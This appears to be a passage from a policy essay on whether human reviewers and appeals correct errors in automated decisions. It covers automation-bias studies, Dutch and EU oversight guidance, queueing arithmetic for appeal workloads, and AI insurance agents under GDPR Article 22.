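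An organisation could also use the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and then make the decision by applying a simple published rule to those facts. An applicant could then check the facts and the rule, much as Marta could check her income. The organisation would lose some of the flexibility that made the language model attractive. If the organisation instead has an employee approve the model's recommendations, the employee may be relying on the same unreliable reasons as the applicant.

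## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Someone who can prove that a decision was wrong still depends on a reviewer to recognise the mistake and reverse it. The reviewer can fail in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, which means deferring too much to a machine. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance that the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens released for consultation, describes people who accept an algorithm's output as true and ignore their own knowledge or observations. The other is algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust that leads people to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more accurate than they are.

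How often reviewers agree with the software doesn't show whether they correct its errors. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100 applications, ten of them wrongly, and a reviewer confirms 90 of the refusals. The reviewer may have caught all ten mistakes, or may have reversed ten correct refusals and missed every mistake. To tell the difference, researchers need cases where the right answer is known, and they have to count separately how often reviewers accept wrong decisions and how often they reject correct ones.

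### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software in government. Green argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty software look safe. An agency can buy a questionable system and blame the employee overseeing it when something goes wrong.

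Green wanted to shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm before adopting one and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. Michigan's unemployment agency could hardly have met that standard, since even among fraud findings that involved an employee, 44% were wrong.

According to the AP's draft, Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, warned again at a 2024 event that an organisation can blame reviewers for harm caused by a system's bad design or by the choice to use the system at all.

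### How people respond to wrong advice

University of Washington researchers had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of jobs, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it about 90% of the time. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

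Professionals with money at stake behaved quite differently in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and decided how much of the proceeds to return. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model left both out.

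1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from a fair or a discriminatory AI model. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them what each model did.

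The advice still influenced the professionals. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women instead. They also ignored much of the useful advice. Most would have earned more by always following either model, though the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants, which may have exaggerated the models' advantage.

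Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Judges may develop algorithm aversion over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

Doctors have shown strong automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45% when the suggestion was wrong.

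*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, suggests that much of the reported automation bias comes from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's output. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no reason to care whether, say, a stranger would reoffend. This explanation is plausible for online workers, but it doesn't account for the radiologists' results, since they were experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

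The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of real decisions in an American child protection agency, reported in *Better Together?* (2025). Teams of social workers there decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a random half of the households, teams discussed the case as usual, without an algorithm's risk scores. For the other half, a social worker read out the children's scores before the discussion. Giving teams the scores reduced hospital stays for child injuries by roughly 30%. The benefit seems to have come from teams combining the scores with what they knew about the allegation, rather than simply following them.

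Green's first argument therefore looks too general. Some people improve on a machine's advice, especially when they have information it lacks and discuss the case with colleagues. But nobody can assume that a particular reviewer will, which supports Green's demand for evidence before an agency relies on that reviewer.

### Time, explanations and incentives

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, a 2024 paper by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, tested whether hurried reviewers make more mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting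 errors worse. The experiment was small, and an expert with a minute to decide is still much better off than a content moderator with a few seconds.

Explanations help if they make the advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants relied on it less blindly when the explanation made its answer much easier to check, or when they could earn more by being right. In the case of Marta, the imaginary applicant whose bank recorded the wrong income, a reviewer can check that figure against a payslip in a minute, but would need hours to check how 40 weighted factors produced a score.

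*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The experiment also measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, so a high figure could partly reflect good advice.

Accountability seems to help too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that counts how many files its reviewers close each day holds them accountable for speed rather than accuracy, which would presumably have a different effect.

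Reviewers can become worse at catching errors as the software improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed applications. Those who had a very good AI system became less careful and judged the applications less accurately than those who had a weaker one. A more accurate system gives reviewers less practice in spotting mistakes. A reviewer who reads 40 files a day would see about two mistakes a day if the system made one in every 20 decisions, but only about one every ten weeks if it made one in every 2,000.

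### Review on appeal

In all these experiments, people made decisions with a machine's advice, and nobody affected by the decisions had objected. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises oversight research for concentrating on the person who uses the AI, and argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can question and reshape it. An appeal reviewer hears from that person, so the experiments don't directly measure how well appeal reviewers do.

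Some of the findings probably apply to appeals too. An appeal reviewer normally already knows the original result and may stick to it. The reviewer also usually works for the organisation that made the decision. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw their role as representing their employer and didn't seem willing to challenge its guidelines. Appeal reviewers may show the same loyalty.

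However, a reviewer who receives an objection knows where to look. If the objection is "You have recorded the wrong income", the reviewer can check the income instead of searching the whole file. The maze experiments suggest that people are less likely to trust a wrong answer when it is easy to check.

Appealed decisions are also likely to include a larger share of mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. This makes a large difference, as the table shows for a hypothetical reviewer who reverses 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones.

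| | Random refusals | Appealed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals before review | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 30 | 240 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 95 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 115 | 220 |

This reviewer more than doubles the number of wrong decisions when reviewing random refusals, but nearly halves it when reviewing appeals. If both kinds of mistake count equally, review improves accuracy when the share of refusals that are wrong is above f / (c + f), where c is the share of wrong refusals the reviewer reverses and f is the share of correct ones. For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%.

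Appeals can therefore be useful even if reviewers do poorly in first-instance experiments. The advantage would shrink if many more people with weak cases appealed, and grow if objections helped reviewers recognise mistakes. An organisation could test whether objections help by giving reviewers files with known right answers and attaching the person's objection to half of them. Some of the objections would need to be mistaken, because otherwise a reviewer who believed every objection would get a perfect score on those files.

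### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

Suppose a system decides 92% of cases correctly, and a reviewer with the same data would get 85% right. If the reviewer replaces the system's decisions with their own, accuracy falls by seven percentage points. A right to human review could then leave people worse off on average.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have and less likely to overreact to striking events.

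In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. An observer can correct it by knowing one such fact that it didn't include, without being better at predicting cinema visits in general.

Contesting a decision can give the reviewer facts that the algorithm lacked. In an example from the AP's draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, when the worker had been at the dentist. Software may also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. The worker's manager may be worse than the algorithm at identifying underperformers, but can easily check whether the worker had a dentist's appointment.

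The danger is that reviewers will too often believe they have found an exceptional fact that justifies overriding the machine. Most of the judges presumably thought they had good reasons for their overrides. An appeal can also contain a moving story that is irrelevant to whether the decision was right, and the judges' record suggests that many reviewers would give it too much weight.

An organisation could reduce this risk by telling reviewers to reverse a decision only if they can identify a wrong record, a relevant fact the system lacked or a rule the system broke. A different impression of the same data wouldn't justify a reversal. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for better guidance on when to override AI, and this rule would provide it. It would prevent some good reversals by unusually perceptive reviewers, but if most reviewers resemble the 90% of judges, it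 would prevent many more bad ones.

The rule has to cover legal objections as well as factual ones, because the more accurate decision isn't always lawful. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic models were right about 91% or 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%. The generic models gained that extra accuracy by using sex and nationality. A reviewer who rejected their advice for that reason would make more prediction errors but could still be doing what the law requires.

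### What the Dutch guidance requires

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published the final version of its guidance in July 2025. Its four parts cover people, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as practical help for organisations. The guidance mainly addresses human involvement before a decision, which determines whether the decision counts as solely automated. Courts have considered whether the involvement of Uber's employees and Schufa's customers met that test.

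In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) applied the same standard to reviews after a decision. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the Dutch tax administration, it wrote that human intervention before or after a decision is meaningful if a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences. It also warned that offering a review afterwards doesn't make an otherwise prohibited automated decision lawful.

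Reviewers first need real authority to overrule the algorithm. The AP's draft describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves, so they rarely corrected anything. But the experiments show that authority isn't enough. Participants in the hiring experiment were free to ignore the AI and mostly followed it when it was strongly biased.

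The guidance asks for a manageable workload, and the draft sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. The pathology experiment gives the workload requirement only modest support, but real reviewers often have other work as well. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent in customer service in 2024, the 302 employees in the treatment group supervised the agent's chats while handling other chats themselves.

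Under the guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. This is probably its most useful requirement, since the judges who improved on the algorithm did so partly by using extra information. But too much data can overwhelm reviewers, according to the draft, and in the apartment-price experiments people who saw a model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large errors.

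The order in which reviewers see information also matters. The draft warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how a reviewer interprets everything they read afterwards, and suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. An appeal reviewer could read the person's objection and documents and write down a provisional decision before looking at the score.

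The AP considers a reviewer competent if they can make the decision and broadly understand how the algorithm works. If nobody can do both, the draft suggests using a team. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025) reports that some respondents to the consultation objected that certain algorithms are impossible for reviewers to follow. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise in the subject reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Competence also can't make up for bad advice. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers with factual questions, but only when the chatbots were accurate.

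The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the list also says that reviewers should be able to act without fear of repercussions. A later EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight of high-risk processing and allows lighter checks elsewhere.

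An organisation can meet all of these conditions and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes, so it has to measure their performance. The final Dutch guidance recommends tracking how often reviewers override the algorithm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A rate close to zero is a useful warning sign, but a high rate is little evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, because they may be rejecting good advice, as the professionals discussed earlier often did.

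The draft's other, much better suggestion is that an organisation secretly insert wrong outputs among the real ones and see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer confirms 16 of 20 planted mistakes, the organisation knows that the review is close to rubber-stamping, whatever its procedures require. It should also insert correct outputs that look suspicious, to find out how many the reviewer would reverse.

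The tax administration had over 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for checks. It told the AP that humans were involved in more than three quarters of them, that almost 15% had no human involvement, and that it didn't know about a few. The AP asked it to find out whether the reported involvement was meaningful.

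## The arithmetic of review when decisions multiply

Software can refuse a million people in a month, far more than a careful reviewer can check in that time. Human review can keep up only if wronged people file challenges and the organisation has enough reviewers to hear them. A simple model shows how these two conditions interact.

### Workload and coverage

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
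|---|---|---|
| N | Adverse decisions a month | 1,000,000 |
| e | Share of them that are wrong | 5% |
| a | Contest rate among people with wrong decisions | 10% |
| b | Contest rate among people with right decisions | 2% |
| t | Hours per review | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that a review corrects an error | 80% |

Reviews a month = N(ea + (1 − e)b)

Share of errors corrected = ar

The first formula adds the challenges from people who received wrong decisions to those from people who received correct ones. The second multiplies a and r because an error is corrected only if the person challenges it and the reviewer then recognises it.

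With these figures, 5,000 of the 50,000 wronged people file a challenge, and so do 19,000 people whose decisions were right. The 24,000 reviews take 12,000 hours, which is full-time work for 100 reviewers who each spend 120 hours a month on cases. The reviewers correct 4,000 errors, or 8% of the total. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 10%, because the other 45,000 wronged people don't file a challenge.

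Now suppose the organisation puts a button marked "contest" beside every decision, and a rises to 60% and b to 20%.

| | Few people challenge | Filing is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges to wrong decisions | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Challenges to right decisions | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 100 | 917 |
| Errors corrected | 4,000 (8%) | 24,000 (48%) |
| Hours per corrected error | 3.0 | 4.6 |

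The organisation corrects six times as many errors with nine times the staff. The extra staff still look like good value if each error is a wrongly refused benefit or a lost job.

If the organisation keeps its 100 reviewers instead, each challenge gets a little over three minutes. If reviewing that quickly pushes r below about 13%, the organisation would correct fewer errors than before, even though six times as many wronged people had complained.

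The model also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake. If reviewers overturn 10% of the correct decisions they examine, the 4,000 corrections come with 1,900 new errors, and the 24,000 corrections with 19,000. Easier filing still improves accuracy overall, but by much less than the table shows.

### What a random audit adds

An organisation could also check a random sample of 1,000 of its million decisions, which takes 500 hours. For a sample of n decisions and an error rate of e, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). At an error rate of 5%, that is 1.4 percentage points, so 19 out of 20 such audits would give an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%. The margin hardly depends on the total number of decisions, N. If the organisation made ten million decisions a month, the same 500 hours would give the same precision, but the work of hearing challenges would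 grow tenfold.

But the audit reaches only about 50 of the 50,000 people wronged. It also needs more accurate reviewers than those in the model, because reviewers who miss a fifth of errors would find only 40 of those 50 and report an error rate of 4%. Spending two hours on each case instead of half an hour would still take only 2,000 hours.

Reviewers can find individual victims with less work by examining challenged decisions than by sampling at random. About 21% of the challenged decisions in the first scenario are wrong, compared with 5% of a random sample. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains that appeals use what the parties know about mistakes, so a higher tribunal has to look at only some of the cases. In the model, this advantage exists only if a is larger than b. If people couldn't tell whether their decision was wrong and so challenged right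 and wrong decisions equally often, a challenged case would be no more likely to contain an error than a random one.

### One defect behind many errors

Suppose a single defect, such as a faulty rule for converting annual income into monthly income, causes 40,000 of the 50,000 errors. At the original rates, 4,000 of those people challenge their decisions and 3,200 win, which leaves 36,800 with the wrong decision.

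If the first upheld challenge makes the organisation rerun every like case, one half-hour review corrects all 40,000. Together with the challenges to unrelated errors, this raises the share of errors corrected from 8% to about 82%. (Whether the law should require such reruns is a separate question.)

The contest rate then hardly matters for this defect. If only one affected person in 10,000 filed, there would be four challenges, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.8%. That calculation assumes reviewers err independently. If they all misread the same rule, as the Dutch courts did for years in the childcare benefits cases, they would reject all four.

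An audit would probably catch this defect too, since about 40 of its 1,000 cases would show it, but it would probably miss a rarer one. If a defect affects 100 people in a million, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any of them, whereas about ten of the 100 would file challenges at the original rate.

Somebody still has to notice that the challenges are alike. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal harms, but people can act on the reports only after someone has combined them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining them with a statistical test that compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system, and updates the result as each complaint arrives.

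Suppose people over 60 are 10% of a lender's applicants but file 17.5% of the complaints. They might just complain more readily. But if they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmed person as applicants in general, the lender harms them at least 1.4 times as often as the average applicant (1.75 divided by 1.25). Dai and colleagues tried the method on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that researchers had first needed to find them.

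The weak point is the 1.25, because complaints alone can't show how readily a group complains. An organisation accused of discrimination could always reply that the group just complains a lot. An audit of a few hundred decisions from that group would help settle the matter.

### When the backlog never stops growing

The 100 reviewers can handle 24,000 challenges a month. If 26,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 2,000 every month. The expected wait is roughly the backlog divided by the number of cases completed each month, so someone who files after a year will wait about a month. If 220,000 arrive each month, the backlog passes 2.3 million within a year, and someone who files then will wait about eight years.

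Queueing theorists call a queue stable if average arrivals stay below capacity. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of work shared between people and AI, points out that keeping waits acceptable is a stricter requirement than stability. Challenges arrive unevenly, and a team with hardly any spare time can't catch up after a busy week. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is four times the length of a review if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time.

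Giving reviewers an AI assistant may save less time than it seems to. *Queue & AI* counts all the human time a case takes, including time spent fixing mistakes the review missed. If AI drafts cut a review from 30 minutes to 20, but one case in five later needs an hour of corrections, the average rises to 32 minutes and the queue gets longer.

Medicare has had an unstable queue of this kind. In 2010 the government fully introduced an audit programme that paid contractors according to the overpayments they recovered from hospitals and other providers, who could appeal. *American Hospital Association, et al v. Sylvia Burwell* (Tatel, 2016), a federal appeals court ruling, describes what followed. Appeals to administrative law judges rose from 59,600 in the 2011 financial year to more than 384,000 in 2013, but the judges could decide only about 72,000 a year. By July 2014 the backlog exceeded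 800,000 cases, about 11 years' work. The law gave the judges 90 days for each case, but appeals decided in early 2015 had waited 572 days on average.

The health department had tried to increase capacity. The average judge's output had more than doubled since 2009, and new funding paid for about 10% more judges, but new appeals still arrived at more than five times the rate the judges could handle. Many of the waiting appeals had merit, since the government's lawyer conceded that 43% of appeals to the judges succeeded.

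In 2018 a court ordered the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to clear its backlog of appeals by the end of the 2022 financial year. The government's lawyers had told the court that extra funding and fewer appeals from the audit programme were already easing the problem, according to the American Hospital Association (2018). The association's *As a result of AHA lawsuit, HHS continues to reduce appeals backlog* (2022) reports that the backlog had fallen from 426,594 to 52,641 by the end of 2021. HHS also screens new appeals to give patients' own cases priority over those of hospitals, which limits the harm to the people least able to wait.

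The Medicare queue grew largely because the contractors made many more adverse decisions, which increased N. An organisation that replaces employees with software could lengthen the queue at its own appeals office in the same way, and much faster.

### Putting a price on review

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) is about how institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals can keep checking submissions properly when AI lets people write far more of them. Its basic condition is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L the review time each needs and C the review time available. For challenges to automated decisions, V corresponds to the number of reviews in the model above, and L corresponds to t.

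Naito assumes that workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, such as ten new hires, so workload eventually exceeds capacity. If an organisation receives 24,000 challenges a month and has enough staff to handle 48,000, growth of 30% a year will fill that capacity in 2.6 years. Doubling the staff adds another 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% at the start would make the original staff sufficient for about five years. Hiring can prevent overload permanently only if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as workload.

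Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters review. A formula scores each submission by things a computer can count, such as its length and number of references, relative to the median in its field. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue, and the institution caps the hours its reviewers spend. Anyone who sends an unusually heavy submission, or more than their allowance, has to give up some of their own time. In the paper's example, the person waits at an office that checks their identity, for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to a threshold. A submission at eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait.

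The waiting room makes people spend time rather than money because wealth varies far more than the hours people have. A fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude almost everyone else. Naito offers the waiting room only as proof that such a system is possible and hopes for a less burdensome one.

In a simulation, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. Naito chose the input ranges without data from any real institution, and the advantage mostly disappeared if people learned to get around the score within about six years. The cap protects reviewers from overload but does not stop the backlog from growing. If demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the institution has to admit an ever smaller share of it.

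The proposal fits challenges to automated decisions rather badly. Naito limits the argument to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, and excludes hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, because a hospital controls its own caseload. A deciding organisation also largely controls its caseload, since people can only challenge decisions it has made about them. A million adverse decisions, with one challenge per decision, can lead to at most a million reviews, which would take about 4,200 reviewers. An organisation that can't hire them can make fewer automated decisions or more accurate ones. The warning about capacity still applies to such an organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also lists overloaded human oversight among the dangers of using many AI agents together.

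### The access-to-justice objection

Charging for review also deters people with good cases. In 2013, the British government introduced fees for employment tribunals, which had been free. A claim cost £390 or £1,200 depending on its type, according to *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (Reed, 2017), the Supreme Court judgment that later struck the fees down. The government wanted users to bear some of the cost and hoped to discourage weak claims. Its more pessimistic forecast was that claims would fall by 5% for every £100 charged, or about 20% for a £390 fee.

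New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017) reports that claims fell by up to 70% after tribunal fees were introduced. According to Littleton Chambers (2020), the fall was particularly large among low-value claims, and the government conceded that it had no evidence that the remaining claims were mainly the stronger ones.

If a fee cut both contest rates in the model by 70%, the organisation would need only 30 reviewers, but it would correct 2.4% of its errors instead of 8%. A fee improves the mix of cases only if it lowers b, the contest rate for correct decisions, proportionally more than a, the rate for wrong ones, and people often can't tell which kind of decision they received. Reed notes that claimants find it hard to predict whether they will win, partly because they lack legal advice and the employer's explanation. Prediction is at least as hard for someone refused by software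 they can't inspect.

The court also held that an affordable fee can be unlawful if it makes bringing a claim pointless, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of the case (2017). A sensible person would not pay £390 to recover £200 unless they were almost sure of winning and getting the fee back. This matters for automated decisions because they are often about small sums.

Rationing review by waiting time, as Naito proposes, avoids some of this but not all. Naito acknowledges that waiting is hardest on people who are disabled, poor or live far away, and that the rich can hire others to wait for them, and suggests exemptions for hardship and priority for urgent cases. Naito also accepts that a limit on submissions is much harder to justify in court than at a journal, because access to court is a right. Naito's best reply is that overloaded institutions already ration review through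 delay and carelessness, as the Medicare appeals show. That is true, but with automated decisions it would be fairer to make the deciding organisation pay for every review. It would then have a reason to make fewer mistakes, whereas charging the challenger gives it a reason to make more.

### Deterrence

Expected cost per wrongful decision = chance of a challenge × chance that it succeeds × cost of losing

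Suppose an agency wrongly refuses people €500 each. If 10% of them contest the refusal (a) and 80% of those challenges succeed (r), the agency loses 8% of the time. If losing means only paying the €500, the expected cost is €40 per refusal and the agency keeps €460 on average. Losing would have to cost €6,250 (€500 divided by 0.08) to remove the gain. If easier filing raised a to 60%, about €1,040 would be enough.

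A duty to rerun similar cases reduces what an agency gains from a repeated error more than any plausible fine for a single error would. In the example of the shared defect, the agency wrongly keeps €500 in each of 40,000 cases, or €20 million in total. Individual challenges recover 8% of that, leaving the agency with €18.4 million. If losing one challenge reopens all the cases, the agency must repay the full €20 million and gains only the use of the money in the meantime.

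*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) analyses the same effect mathematically. In its basic version, decision-makers know exactly when a bad decision would provoke an appeal, so they avoid such decisions and nobody appeals. A low contest rate could therefore be a sign of success, but only if people recognise bad decisions and appeal whenever it is worthwhile. The large failures in Australia and Michigan appear to fall far short of these conditions. The threat of appeal also does nothing to prevent errors in a person's favour.

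Shavell also compares appeals with random monitoring and finds that either can be better. Monitoring always costs money because the inspector must check decisions without knowing which are bad, whereas appeals are "monitoring from below by an informed party". With the figures used here, an audit checks one decision in a thousand, so a regulator that penalised only the errors it found would have to charge €500,000 for each one to remove a €500 gain. It would do better to base the penalty on the estimated error rate across all decisions.

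The basic version of Shavell's model supports subsidising appeals, because cheaper appeals make the threat stronger. Once appeals take up reviewers' time, though, a subsidy may cost more than it is worth. The British government made the opposite mistake when it introduced employment tribunal fees. Its impact assessment assumed, as Reed points out, that claims benefited only the parties and the tribunal. Ford's *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law* criticises the policy for ignoring the public function of individual claims. The Supreme Court similarly said, in a passage quoted in Littleton Chambers' *Supreme Court holds Employment Tribunal Fees Order unlawful*, that Parliament did not expect every breach of employment rights to lead to a claim, but that it had to be possible to bring one.

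### Which figures are known

Every organisation can count its adverse decisions, its challenges and the hours its reviewers work. Some American insurers and large online platforms have to publish some of these figures. But a count of challenges gives only the overall contest rate, which combines a and b. To separate them, an organisation has to know which decisions were wrong, including those nobody challenged.

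Medicare Advantage data allow a very rough estimate of the share of wrong refusals that appeals correct. In 2019 patients challenged 7.5% of refusals and won about 80% of those challenges, so appeals reversed about 6% of all refusals. An official check of a random sample from the same year found that 13% of refusals should have been approvals. If every reversed refusal was one of these errors, appeals corrected nearly half of them. If reviewers also made no mistakes, patients would have contested about 46% of wrong refusals and 2% of right ones. The true share corrected is probably lower, because some patients won with new documents, and it is probably lower still for people rejected by a lender's or employer's software.

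The error rate e varies so much between systems that no general figure would be useful. It was 85% for the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone. An organisation can estimate r by planting known errors among the real cases, but there is no good general estimate for reviewers who hear appeals, and 80% may be optimistic.

The review time t isn't constant either. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a study of appeals in online retail, examined 27 cases and found that those ending in a reversal took 4.9 investigative steps on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. If reviewing a right decision took half an hour and reviewing a wrong one took 2.4 times as long, the organisation with 24,000 challenges would need about 130 reviewers instead of 100. The sample is tiny and steps vary in length, but an organisation that bases its staffing on its quickest cases will leave too little time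 to review the decisions it got wrong.

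## AI agents as decision makers and AI on both sides of an appeal

A credit score comes from one calculation, so a borrower who disputes it at least knows which output to dispute. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools with little supervision. It may reach a refusal through dozens of small choices, and the affected person usually sees only the last one. People also use AI to write appeals, and organisations are starting to use it to review them.

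### One claim from intake to closure

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI agent to handle water damage claims. Nadia claims €6,000 for a floor ruined by a burst pipe. The agent reads her form and photographs, asks a repair firm for an inspection report, buys a fraud score from a data company and compares everything with the policy. It then pays or refuses the claim and closes the file.

The repair firm also has an agent, which summarises the inspector's notes. The inspector recorded old damp in a bathroom unrelated to the claim, but the summary reads only "long-term damp present". The policy excludes slow leaks, so the insurer's agent refuses the claim.

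*Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance that the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published in February 2026, describes how an agent's errors compound. An agent may write a poor database query, get incomplete data, treat the data as complete and then carry out the wrong task. If an agent handles each claim in eight steps, each step is right 98% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, it gets about 85% of claims right. With 20 steps, it gets about 67% right. Real agents may do better because they sometimes notice and repair mistakes, but the accuracy of one step is still a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole process.

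The refusal followed almost directly from a few words in the repair firm's summary, although the refusal itself looks like the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to Nadia's fraud score if the score had led to the refusal. It fits the damp summary less well, because the summary describes a building rather than evaluating a person. Nadia may therefore have no claim under Article 22 against the company that made the mistake.

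### Applying Article 22 to the agent

If the agent refuses claims alone, its decisions are clearly "solely automated". The case is harder if the insurer has an employee approve each refusal, because the agent has already chosen which documents to fetch and what to include in its summary. The employee could think carefully about Nadia's file and still be unable to notice the mistake about the damp. The AEPD advises organisations to check that reviewers can see how the system collected its data and what it left out. An employee who reads only the agent's summary doesn't have that information, so a court could reasonably find that the agent made the decision.

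Losing €6,000 would probably count as a significant effect for most households. The test in the Spanish guidance, which follows earlier EU guidelines, is whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or exclude them from something. A request for another invoice does none of this by itself. But if the agent closes the file because Nadia missed a 14-day deadline for sending the invoice, the request has the effect of a refusal. Michigan's unemployment system did much the same when it treated unanswered questionnaires as evidence of fraud. It makes more sense to judge the whole chain of steps by its outcome than to test each step separately.

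The insurer also needs an exception to the ban, most obviously the one for automation that is necessary for the contract. Employees used to settle these claims, which counts against the insurer. It could reply that after a storm it receives 20,000 claims in a week and only an agent can pay people quickly. That is a good argument for automated payments but not for automated refusals, because the agent could pay the clear claims and leave the rest to employees.

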